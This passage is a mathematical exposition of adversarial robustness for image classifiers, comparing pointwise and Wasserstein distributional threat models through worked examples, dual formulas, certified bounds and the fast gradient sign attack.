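| All four | 1.375 | 2.9375 |

Under $W_1$, flipping the first three inputs uses 0.625 of the budget. The remaining 0.375 is enough to flip exactly half of the last input's probability, so the attacker flips 87.5% of the total probability and accuracy is 12.5%. Under $W_2$, flipping the first three inputs uses 0.6875. The remaining 0.3125 is enough to flip 0.3125/2.25, or about 14%, of the last input's probability, so accuracy is about 21.5%.

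Flipping "half of an input" can mean that the attacker flips it with probability one half, which keeps the average transport cost within the budget. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) constructs the worst-case distribution for finite data in this way. But a real test set contains each picture once, and an attacker who submits a single altered copy of the set cannot split an input. In the example, that attacker flips three inputs under either distance, so both accuracies are 25%.

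The gap between 12.5% and 25% is large only because there are four inputs. The greedy plan splits at most one input, so forbidding splits raises accuracy by less than $1/N$ on a set of $N$ equally weighted inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that is less than 0.01 percentage points.

### A pointwise attack with a larger radius

The greedy plan flips all inputs up to some distance $t$ and leaves the rest unmoved. A pointwise attacker with radius $t$ would cause the same errors, apart from a possible split at exactly $t$. Blanchet and Murthy prove a general version of this for insurance and queueing problems, where the event might be an insurer running out of money. For a classifier, the event is an error. They show that the event's worst-case probability over the ball equals the original probability of a larger event, which contains every outcome whose transport cost to the first event is below some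 threshold.

The budget sets the radius $t$ through

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[D^p\,\mathbf 1\{D\le t\}\big]=\varepsilon^p,$$

provided that the left-hand side does not jump at $t$. If it does, as with finite data, the attacker splits the probability there.

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(s)$ be the pointwise adversarial accuracy at radius $s$, which is the probability that $D>s$, and let $\mathrm{Acc}_p(\varepsilon)$ be the adversarial accuracy over the $W_p$ ball. Because the attacker flips the nearest inputs first, the inputs that remain correct are the furthest ones. The flipped probability at distances beyond $s$ is therefore $\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(s)-\mathrm{Acc}_p(\varepsilon)$, or zero if that is negative. Adding up the cost over all distances gives an equation for $\alpha=\mathrm{Acc}_p(\varepsilon)$:

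$$\int_0^\infty p\,s^{p-1}\max\{\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(s)-\alpha,\,0\}\,ds=\varepsilon^p,$$

unless the budget is large enough to flip every input that can be flipped.

For $p=1$, this can be shown on a plot of pointwise accuracy against radius. The area below the curve and above a horizontal line at height $\alpha$ must equal $\varepsilon$. In the four-input example, the curve is at 1 up to a radius of 0.5, at 0.5 up to 1.5, at 0.25 up to 3, and at zero beyond that. With the line at 0.125, the area is $0.4375+0.375+0.1875=1$, as required. For other values of $p$, the horizontal axis is $s^p$ and the area must equal $\varepsilon^p$.

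For a fixed classifier and a loss that counts errors, the curve of pointwise accuracy against radius determines distributional accuracy for every $p$ and every $\varepsilon$. The complete distributional curve also determines the pointwise one. When the attacker has reached distance $t$, a small increase in $\varepsilon^p$ raises the distributional error by $1/t^p$ times that increase. The slope of the distributional error against $\varepsilon^p$ therefore gives $t$, and one can rebuild the pointwise curve from the slopes.

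At a single fixed radius, the two threat models give the defender different objectives for choosing a classifier. Under the pointwise model, it matters only whether each $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so an input just beyond $\varepsilon$ is as good as one far away. Under the distributional model, every increase in $D$ among the inputs that the attacker flips increases the perturbation the attack requires. Ho-Nguyen and Wright express this through the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst share of outcomes. The worst-case error is at most $\rho$ exactly when $\rho$ times the average of $D^p$ over the share $\rho$ of inputs with the smallest $D$ is at least $\varepsilon^p$.

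They also show how the solutions of the two problems differ for small budgets on finite data. Suppose that some classifier makes no errors, and define a classifier's margin as its smallest $D$ over the data. If the largest achievable margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, any classifier whose margin exceeds $\varepsilon$ solves the pointwise problem. When the radius is small enough, only the classifiers with the largest margin solve the distributional problem.

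### When the distributional attacker gains strictly

If $\varepsilon>0$, $p$ is finite, and some inputs survive the pointwise attack but would be misclassified under a larger, finite perturbation, then the distributional attacker causes strictly more errors than the pointwise attacker with the same radius.

The proof counts the unspent budget. Flipping every input within $\varepsilon$ costs at most $\varepsilon^p$ times the share of such inputs, which is $1-\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(\varepsilon)$. At least $\varepsilon^p\,\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(\varepsilon)$ is left over, and the attacker can spend it on the survivors. If all of them lie within some distance $R$ of an error, then

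$$\mathrm{Acc}_p(\varepsilon)\le\mathrm{Acc}_\infty(\varepsilon)\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon^p}{R^p}\Big).$$

The condition that distances be finite is mild. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so no two pictures are more than 1 apart in the $l_\infty$ norm. If a classifier uses at least two labels, every picture, whatever its label, has an error within that distance. Only a classifier that gives every possible picture the same label fails the condition.

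With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this bound guarantees a gain of only about 3.1% of the pointwise accuracy under $W_1$ and 0.1% under $W_2$. The actual gain depends on how many inputs lie just beyond $\varepsilon$.

The two threat models differ most clearly when the budget $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is less than the distance $\eta$ from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified input, the pointwise attacker cannot cause any new errors. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the distributional attacker still adds $(\varepsilon/\eta)^p$ to the error rate, as long as the budget is too small to move all of an input's probability mass across the boundary. In the four-input example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, accuracy is 100% pointwise, 96% under $W_2$ and 80% under $W_1$. All the new errors come from the inputs at distance 0.5. On a real test set, an attacker that could not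 split an input's mass would cause none.

Therefore, no classifier that uses two or more labels can reach 100% accuracy under a distributional threat with finite $p$ and a positive radius, even if it agrees with a careful person on every picture. At $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $l_\infty$ norm, the accuracy of a classifier that does agree is at most 96.9% under $W_1$, because the attacker can turn some pictures of cats into genuine pictures of dogs while leaving them labelled as cats. Under the pointwise model, 100% accuracy is possible, but Pydi and Jog note that this requires the classes to be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

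### No limit on a single image

The cats that became dogs point to a limit that the distributional model lacks. If the attacker moves a fraction $m$ of the inputs by the same distance $R$ and leaves the others alone, the cost is $mR^p$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^p$ gives

$$R=\varepsilon\,m^{-1/p}.$$

As $m$ shrinks, $R$ grows without bound for every finite $p$. With $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $l_\infty$ norm, the largest change to a colour value is:

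| Share of images moved | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 25% | 32/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| 10% | 80/255 | 25/255 | 8/255 |
| 1% | whole range | 80/255 | 8/255 |
| 0.1% | whole range | 253/255 | 8/255 |

In a test set of 10,000 images, the attacker could completely replace 313 images under $W_1$ and nine under $W_2$. An attacker who only wants errors has no reason to change an image that much when a smaller change would cause an error. But if a classifier is robust enough that its nearest errors lie at a distance of 80/255, the attacker will move images that far, even if they no longer match their labels.

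A modeller can restore the limit by combining the average budget with a cap on how far each input can move. The attacker then solves the same knapsack problem without the inputs that would have to move further than the cap to be misclassified. A cap equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the pointwise model, and removing the cap gives the ordinary distributional one. In the four-input example, a cap of 2 puts the last input out of reach and makes accuracy 25% under both $W_1$ and $W_2$. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026), which is about model risk rather than machine learning, gives a dual formula for worst cases under several transport budgets at once. The formula allows infinite costs, so one of the costs can encode the cap by being infinite for any move beyond it.

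### Equal radii are not equally strong attacks

Experiments often set the same $\varepsilon$ for both threat models. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.6%, using an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255 throughout. The strongest attacks they tried reduced accuracy to 55.5% for $p=\infty$, 25.2% for $p=2$ and 12.9% for $p=1$. Because the balls are nested, the true worst-case accuracies must follow this order, so only the sizes of the drops are informative. They describe how far this network's inputs lie from its errors. Pointwise attacks at larger radii would uncover the same errors, so the drops are not evidence of a weakness that pointwise testing would miss. Bai and colleagues also compare the models at equal radii, although they remark that smaller budgets suit the stronger $W_2$ attack.

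One remedy is to choose the radii so that the attacks do equal damage. A pointwise attack with radius $\varepsilon$, trimmed so that it moves each flipped input only as far as the nearest error and leaves the rest alone, has a $W_p$ cost of

$$\varepsilon_p=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[D^p\,\mathbf 1\{D\le\varepsilon\}\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A distributional attacker with this radius flips exactly the same inputs. In the four-input example, a pointwise radius of 1 corresponds to a $W_1$ radius of 0.25 and a $W_2$ radius of about 0.35.

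The match holds for one classifier at a time. If the two nearest inputs were at distance 1 instead of 0.5, pointwise accuracy at radius 1 would still be 50%, but the matching $W_1$ radius would be 0.5. At the old radius of 0.25, the $W_1$ attacker could flip the classification of only a quarter of the probability mass. A benchmark that used one fixed pair of radii would therefore favour some classifiers over others.

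The choice of threat model can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier F has half its inputs at distance 0.1 and half at 1.1, and classifier G has 60% at 0.9 and 40% at 10. At $\varepsilon=1$, pointwise accuracy is 50% for F and 40% for G. Under $W_1$, the attacker can flip all of F's inputs using 0.6 of the budget, so F's accuracy is 0%, while G's is 35.4%. F is ahead pointwise only for radii from 0.9 up to 1.1, so the reversal depends on choosing a budget in that range. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) likewise criticizes pointwise tests used on their own, because an evaluator can make either of two classifiers look much better than the other by choosing the threshold.

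Comparing whole curves avoids this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the error as a function of $\varepsilon$, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the corresponding accuracy curve as the main tool for evaluation. If one classifier's pointwise curve is nowhere below another's, the equation for $\alpha$ implies that its distributional accuracy is at least as high for every $p$ and every $\varepsilon$. The ranking depends on the threat model only when the curves cross.

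Such a curve need not take much more computation than a test at one radius. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) obtains it from attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, by counting how many of those changes are smaller than each $\varepsilon$. Solving the knapsack problem with the same distances gives an accuracy for any $W_p$ budget. An attack may miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are at least as large as the true ones. Both the pointwise curve and the distributional accuracies computed from it are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

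## Formulas and guarantees for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball

The greedy plan gives the exact worst case when the loss counts errors and we know the distance from each input to its nearest error. For a large network those distances are hard to compute exactly, and training needs a smooth loss rather than an error count. Running an attack is not enough for a guarantee, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a guarantee requires an upper bound that holds everywhere in the ball.

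### The dual formula

For a loss $g(x,y)$ and finite $p$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P[g^\lambda]\Big\},\qquad g^\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{g(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_r^p\big\}.$$

Blanchet and Murthy, and independently Gao and Kleywegt, proved versions of this and made them public within days of each other. The left side is a search over all distributions in the ball, while the right side is a search for a single number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, with a separate search around each input.

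The multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the attacker's fixed budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, which here is the $p$-th power of the distance moved. Then $g^\lambda(x,y)$ is the most this attacker can gain from one input, counting the loss at the destination minus the penalty for the move. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty for using the whole budget. A small $\lambda$ makes long moves worthwhile, so $g^\lambda$ is large, while a large $\lambda$ makes $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ large.

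One half of the formula takes three lines, and Blanchet and Murthy begin with it. By the definition of $g^\lambda$, every move from $x$ to $x'$ satisfies $g(x',y)\le g^\lambda(x,y)+\lambda\|x'-x\|_r^p$. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a coupling $\pi$ that reaches it at a cost of at most $\varepsilon^p$. Averaging over $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\le\mathbb{E}_P[g^\lambda]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|_r^p\le\mathbb{E}_P[g^\lambda]+\lambda\varepsilon^p.$$

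So every $\lambda\ge0$ yields a valid upper bound. It is harder to prove that the best $\lambda$ makes the bound equal to the worst-case expected loss. Both proofs assume an upper semicontinuous loss. Gao and Kleywegt prove equality by constructing distributions in the ball whose expected loss approaches the bound. Forbidding label changes makes some transport costs infinite, and *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) states a version of the result that allows infinite costs.

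The four inputs at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from misclassification show the formula at work. Under $W_1$ with $\varepsilon=1$ and a loss that counts errors, an input brings in 0 if it stays and $1-\lambda D$ if the attacker flips it, so $g^\lambda=\max\{0,1-\lambda D\}$. At $\lambda=1/3$ the right side is

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big(\tfrac56+\tfrac56+\tfrac12+0\big)=0.875,$$

which is the 87.5% error rate that the greedy plan gave. At $\lambda=0.5$ the result is 0.94 and at $\lambda=0.2$ it is 0.925, both true bounds but weaker ones. The best price is $1/t^p$, where $t$ is the distance at which the budget runs out, here 3.

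Gao and Kleywegt also describe the worst distribution for $N$ inputs and a general loss. If a worst distribution exists, there is one supported on at most $N+1$ points. It moves all the mass of every input but one to a point that attains the supremum in $g^\lambda$, and may split the mass of the remaining input between two such points. The single split in the greedy plan is a special case.

The best $\lambda$ is easy to find because the expression in braces is convex in $\lambda$. The search around each input is hard because, for a neural network, $g(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_r^p$ can have many local peaks. A search that stops at a peak below the highest one returns too small a value, so the total may not be an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

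### A price fixed in advance

Sinha and colleagues avoid both difficulties by fixing the multiplier, which they call $\gamma$, at a large value in advance. They use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and train the network to minimise the average of $g^\gamma$.

A large $\gamma$ helps because it makes the penalized loss concave. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the loss then curves upwards by at most $\kappa$, while the term $-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$ curves downwards by $2\gamma$. If $2\gamma>\kappa$, the sum is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent from the original picture converges to it quickly. The paper instead requires $\gamma\geq\kappa$ because it allows any transport cost with a curvature of at least 1. For the one-dimensional loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$, the second derivative never exceeds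 1/4, so any $\gamma$ above 1/8 is enough.

This requires a finite $\kappa$, but the gradient of a ReLU unit jumps at zero, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units. In their MNIST experiment with smooth units, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent might have missed the global maximum.

Their certificate covers the true distribution $P$ and not only the sample. For a loss between 0 and some bound, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $N$ training examples,

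$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\le\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g^\gamma(x_i,y_i)+e_N(t)$$

for all network parameters, all $\varepsilon$ and all $\gamma$ at once. The error term $e_N(t)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ but grows with the variety of networks that training could have produced. Sinha and colleagues warn that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate against losses on test data. One can instead apply the dual formula to the test set itself. No error term is then necessary, but the bound covers only attacks on those test pictures. It also covers pointwise attacks of radius $\varepsilon$.

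The results above concern the loss, but when the loss is cross-entropy they also bound the error rate. If a model misclassifies a picture, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that picture is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the worst-case loss divided by 0.69. A certified loss of 0.2 would limit the error rate to 29%.

The certificate for a fixed $\gamma$ holds for every radius $\varepsilon$, but it is tightest at the root mean square distance by which the penalized attacker moves the inputs. This distance depends on the data and the network, so fixing $\gamma$ does not amount to choosing $\varepsilon$. For the loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$ again with $\gamma=1$, the attacker moves the inputs by 0.285 if all are at 0. If all are at 3, where the loss is nearly flat, the attacker moves them by 0.024. Bai and colleagues object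 that earlier work with a fixed multiplier offers no general way to obtain the best attack for a given budget.

For a fixed network, one could search for the penalty that matches a given budget, since raising the penalty never increases the total Wasserstein distance of the attack. But some budgets may be impossible to match exactly. In the four-input example, the attacker flips three inputs when the penalty is slightly above 1/3, for a $W_1$ distance of 0.625, and all four when it is slightly below 1/3, for a distance of 1.375. If the attacker can only move whole inputs, no penalty produces a distance of exactly 1. This gap cannot arise when the penalised loss is strictly concave, because the best destination then varies continuously with the penalty.

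### The first-order effect of a small budget

For small budgets, there is an approximation that needs no multiplier and no search. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the worst expected loss over the ball, and let $G(x,y)$ be the size of the loss gradient at an input, measured so that a small move of length $h$ can raise the loss by about $hG$. If the attacker's limit is in the $l_2$ norm, $G$ is the $l_2$ length of the gradient. If it is in the $l_\infty$ norm, every pixel can move by the full $h$, so $G$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Bai and colleagues take the following expansion from a 2021 theorem by Bartl, Drapeau, Obłój and Wiesel:

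$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[G^q]\big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,\quad p>1.$$

Here $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for terms that become negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient size when $p=\infty$ (so $q=1$), and by $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square gradient size when $p=2$ (so $q=2$).

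A short calculation shows where the exponent $q$ comes from. If the attacker moves each input by a distance $h$ in its steepest direction, the expected loss rises by about $\mathbb{E}_P[hG]$, and the budget requires $\mathbb{E}_P[h^p]\le\varepsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality says that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[hG]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_P[h^p]\big)^{1/p}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[G^q]\big)^{1/q}\le\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[G^q]\big)^{1/q},$$

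with equality when $h$ is proportional to $G^{q-1}$ and uses up the budget. For $p=\infty$ every input moves by $\varepsilon$. For $p=2$ each input moves in proportion to its gradient, a rule that Bai and colleagues turn into an attack.

If half the inputs have $G=0$ and half have $G=2$, the average of $G$ is 1, so the pointwise attacker raises the loss by $\varepsilon$. The root mean square of $G$ is $\sqrt{(0+4)/2}=\sqrt2$, so the $W_2$ attacker raises the loss by about $1.41\varepsilon$. It does this by leaving the inputs with $G=0$ unchanged and moving each of the others by about $1.41\varepsilon$. If every input had $G=1$, both attackers would raise the loss by $\varepsilon$. In general, to first order, the $W_2$ attacker raises the loss by $\sqrt{1+v^2}$ times as much as the pointwise attacker, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the gradient sizes divided by their mean. Sharing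 the budget across inputs therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that gradient sizes differ between inputs.

The case $p=1$ is missing because there the loss far from the data matters however small the budget $\varepsilon$ is. Even with a small budget, the attacker can move a tiny share of the probability a fixed distance $R$, which changes the loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon^p$. This change is negligible next to $\varepsilon$ for $p>1$, but of the same order for $p=1$.

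The dual formula gives the same answer for $p=2$. Near an input, the supremum in $g^\lambda$ adds about $\max_h\{hG-\lambda h^2\}=G^2/4\lambda$ to the loss. If $\Upsilon$ is the root mean square of $G$, the quantity to minimise over $\lambda$ is $\lambda\varepsilon^2+\Upsilon^2/4\lambda$. Its minimum is $\varepsilon\Upsilon$, at $\lambda=\Upsilon/2\varepsilon$. Fixing the penalty $\lambda$ at $\gamma$ therefore corresponds to a radius of about $\Upsilon/2\gamma$. If training against the penalised attacker halves the gradients, it also halves the radius that the network is training against.

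The expansion can overstate the rise in loss because it does not account for the limits of the brightness range, such as the fact that a black pixel cannot get darker. More seriously, it approximates the loss as linear in $\varepsilon$. Bai and colleagues find that the worst-case cross-entropy of a CIFAR-10 network under pointwise attack curves upwards as $\varepsilon$ grows, so the linear approximation underestimates it.

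### A fast estimate of adversarial accuracy

Bai and colleagues use the expansion to estimate how far accuracy can fall. Let $A$ be the ordinary accuracy and $A_\varepsilon$ the adversarial accuracy, and let $C$ and $W$ be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified pictures. Then $V(0)=AC+(1-A)W$. If a picture that changes from correct to wrong raises its loss by about $W-C$, a limit on the rise in loss is also a limit on the number of such changes:

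$$A-A_\varepsilon\le\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-C}+o(\varepsilon).$$

If accuracy is 90%, $C=0.2$ and $W=2.2$, a rise of 0.2 in the loss would lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Replacing the rise with its first-order approximation gives a formula that requires one gradient per image.

Besides a Lipschitz loss, the theorem assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100% throughout the ball. It also assumes that no attack in the ball moves the distribution of correctly classified images, or that of misclassified ones, by more than $o(\varepsilon)$. Bai and colleagues interpret the second condition to mean that the classes are well separated, so small attacks rarely succeed.

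Taken literally, the second assumption fails on any finite test set. If $\varepsilon$ is too small to change any prediction, shifting every correctly classified picture by $\varepsilon$ moves the distribution of those pictures by $\varepsilon$. The inequality still holds there once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because below some radius the pointwise attacker causes no new errors, while the distributional attacker with $p>1$ causes a share of order $\varepsilon^p$. Whether it holds at budgets of practical interest is an empirical question.

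There is also reason to expect large falls in accuracy with small rises in loss, because an attacker who wants errors can stop as soon as a picture crosses the decision boundary. If two classes tie there and share nearly all the probability, the cross-entropy is about 0.69. In the example above, such a flip raises the loss by 0.5 instead of 2, so the same rise of 0.2 could accompany a 40-point fall in accuracy.

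Bai and colleagues tested 60 networks with the $l_\infty$ norm and 20 with the $l_2$ norm, all from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. They report that, despite this worry, the estimate is reliable for small budgets, and they show this for pointwise $l_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255, the usual benchmark budget, it failed for some networks, giving a supposed lower bound that was higher than the upper bound from AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. They attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which underestimates the worst-case loss at that radius.

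The experiments on $W_2$ attacks with the $l_\infty$ norm used budgets of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget. They compared the estimates with accuracy under the paper's own attack, which may not find the worst case, so an estimate below that accuracy could still be above the true adversarial accuracy. The gap between the estimate and the attacked accuracy also varied considerably between networks.

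The method's advantage is speed. For 100 images and a pointwise budget of 8/255, computing the estimate together with a one-step attack took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds. The method is also roughly 50 times faster than the 50-step gradient attacks used elsewhere in the paper.

As a rule of thumb for whether the estimate is safe to use, Bai and colleagues suggest replacing the first-order value with the loss reached by a five-step attack. If the result changes much, they suggest using the new figure and perhaps trying ten steps. This check detects curvature, but it doesn't produce a certificate, because an attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss. The estimate is best suited to ranking many networks with little compute before testing a few of them properly.

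### Lipschitz constants

If the loss $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the worst expected loss over the ball is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[g]+L\varepsilon$ for every $p$ and every $\varepsilon$. This bound follows from the Lipschitz inequality for close distributions and has no $o(\varepsilon)$ term. In the example where half the inputs have $G=0$ and half have $G=2$, $L$ is at least 2, so the bound allows a rise of at least $2\varepsilon$, compared with a first-order rise of $1.41\varepsilon$ under $W_2$ and $\varepsilon$ under the pointwise model. The bound is safe because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, including where there are no data.

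The quick way to find an $L$ for a network is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. For a residual block, which adds its output to its input, the factor is one plus the constant of the inner map. Twelve blocks whose inner maps each have constant 1 would get a combined bound of $2^{12}=4096$, even if the network's true constant is far smaller. The second version of the paper by Le and colleagues applies this method to Transformers, using known bounds for their attention layers.

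For ReLU networks, the same version has a sharper result for $W_1$. A ReLU network divides the input space into cells, and within each cell the class scores are linear functions of the input. Le and colleagues show that the expected loss can rise by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ comes from the steepest cell that inputs can reach. They also construct an attack that achieves a rise of $\ell\varepsilon$ for some $\ell\le L$. The attack moves a tiny share of one training input's probability very far in a direction in which some cell is unbounded, so that the loss keeps rising at a constant rate. If the steepest cell is unbounded in its steepest direction, then $\ell=L$ and the certificate is exact, so the worst expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[g]+L\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$.

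The exactness result requires unbounded inputs. Colour values in real images lie between 0 and 1, so no cell is unbounded, and the attack used to prove the bound tight produces inputs that are not valid images. The upper bound still holds for images, but it is not guaranteed to be tight. The latest version of the paper focuses on classification error and does not list these certificates among its contributions.

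Another way to guarantee accuracy is to prove, for each correctly classified input, that no error lies within some radius. These radii can replace the true distances in the knapsack problem. They never overestimate how far an input must move to be misclassified, so the resulting accuracy is a certified lower bound for any $W_p$ budget. A Lipschitz constant provides such radii. If the true label's score leads by 2 and no score difference changes faster than 10 per unit of distance, the nearest error is at least 0.2 away.

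### Classifiers smoothed with noise

Randomised smoothing is a common source of certified radii. It averages a classifier's answers over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, which makes it possible to prove a radius within which the averaged answer cannot change. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, object that the answer may be wrong throughout that radius, and that a collection of radii does not directly describe performance on the population. They instead bound the smoothed classifier's worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball.

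This method adds noise inside the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues, so the network can use ReLUs instead of smooth activation functions. If the original loss lies between 0 and $B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise changes by at most $2B/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, whatever the network's architecture. With $B=1$ and $\sigma=0.25$, this bound is 32, so the penalised problem is concave for any $\gamma$ above 16. More noise lowers this threshold but also obscures the images the network has to recognise.

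Yang and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's worst loss is no greater than the original classifier's at the same radius. This result is weaker than it seems, because their definition measures distance from the clean data to the attacked data with noise already added. The smoothed classifier's worst loss is therefore a maximum over a smaller set of distributions, which immediately implies the inequality.

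It also means that the noise uses up part of the budget. For a CIFAR-10 picture and $\sigma=0.1$, the noise has an average squared length of $3072\times0.01\approx31$. In a ball around a finite set of pictures, the noise therefore accounts for an $l_2$ radius of about 5.5 before any attack. Benchmarks for attacks on clean pictures commonly use a radius of 0.5, but the two kinds of radius are not comparable.

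### Guarantees for unseen images

For the worst loss over a ball around the sample to cover unseen data as well, the simplest argument needs a radius large enough to take in the true distribution. That radius depends on how quickly the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$ of $N$ examples approaches $P$. Bai and colleagues use a rate from Fournier and Guillin (2015): for data in $n$ dimensions and $1<p<n/2$,

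$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p(\hat P_N,P)\big]\le K N^{-1/n},$$

where $K$ depends on $p$ and $n$. From it they derive bounds on test accuracy and on the worst-case loss under $P$.

This argument guarantees almost nothing for image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, $n=3072$ and $N=50{,}000$, so $N^{-1/n}$ is 0.996, and all 50,000 training images make the bound only 0.4% smaller than a single image would. Halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, a number with 925 digits. Real photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, but even with $n=30$ the factor would be 0.70.

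The ball does not have to contain $P$, however, for the worst loss over it to exceed the true expected loss. For example, suppose the loss is linear and fixed, and the data have standard deviation at most $s$ in every direction. The sampling error in the average loss is of order $s/\sqrt N$ times the slope, while a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ times the slope. With a radius of $2s/\sqrt N$, the worst loss therefore exceeds the true expected loss about 97.5% of the time, in any number of dimensions. For 50,000 examples, this radius is $0.009s$.

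Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, report a general form of this, due to Blanchet and others: radii of order $N^{-1/2}$ are asymptotically optimal, although balls of that size are too small to contain the true distribution with any constant confidence. Their own first bound does not account for model complexity and has the slow rate. They then restrict the set of models and obtain a bound that shrinks essentially like $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension. Bai and colleagues also cite a dimension-free estimate by Gao (2022) for Lipschitz losses and light-tailed distributions.

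The error term of Sinha and colleagues also does not depend on the input dimension, but it grows with the number of adjustable parameters. With $m$ parameters and $N$ training examples, it is of order $\sqrt{m/N}$, multiplied by constants that depend on the loss. For ten million parameters and 50,000 pictures, the square root alone is about 14. By comparison, a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3.

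Birrell and Shen give the most recent guarantees, which fit adversarial training more closely because the radius is small but stays fixed as the sample grows. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any network in a family can achieve on the sample with the lowest it can achieve on the true distribution. For a loss between 0 and $B$, the probability that one exceeds the other by $2D_N+t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2N/B^2)$. With $B=1$, $N=50{,}000$ and $t=0.01$, that is less than 1 in 20,000. A second theorem covers the network that training finds. If that network is close to optimal on the sample, its worst-case loss on the true distribution is, with high probability, within about $4D_N$ of the best possible.

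The term $D_N$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and does not depend on the radius. Birrell and Shen point out that one earlier bound for a fixed radius contains a factor that grows without bound as the radius shrinks, and that others do not tend to zero as the number of examples grows. Their theorems require the loss to be Lipschitz in the input and hold for a wide range of transport costs. One such cost is zero up to a distance $\delta$ and infinite beyond it, which is the pointwise model. Another allows moves beyond $\delta$ at a penalty. For classifiers, the guarantees extend under further assumptions to attackers who both move and reweight examples.

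$D_N$ measures how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the family. Robust training adds little to this count, and nothing for the pointwise model, because the multiplier drops out of the dual formula. Birrell and Shen conclude that robust training does not significantly weaken the statistical bounds compared with ordinary training. For a network with far more parameters than training images, such bounds are usually too loose to be informative even for ordinary training.

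## Attacks with a fixed limit on every input

An attack algorithm searches for an altered picture that the network gets wrong. Under the pointwise threat model, it can handle pictures one at a time. Most attack algorithms use the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

### One step along the gradient

Write $g=\nabla_xL(f_\theta(x),y)$ for that gradient. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under an $l_\infty$ limit the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ freely between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the sum is largest when every colour value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced in 2014:

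$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

The attacker then clips any value outside $[0, 1]$ to the nearest endpoint. Under an $l_2$ limit, the step is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$ instead.

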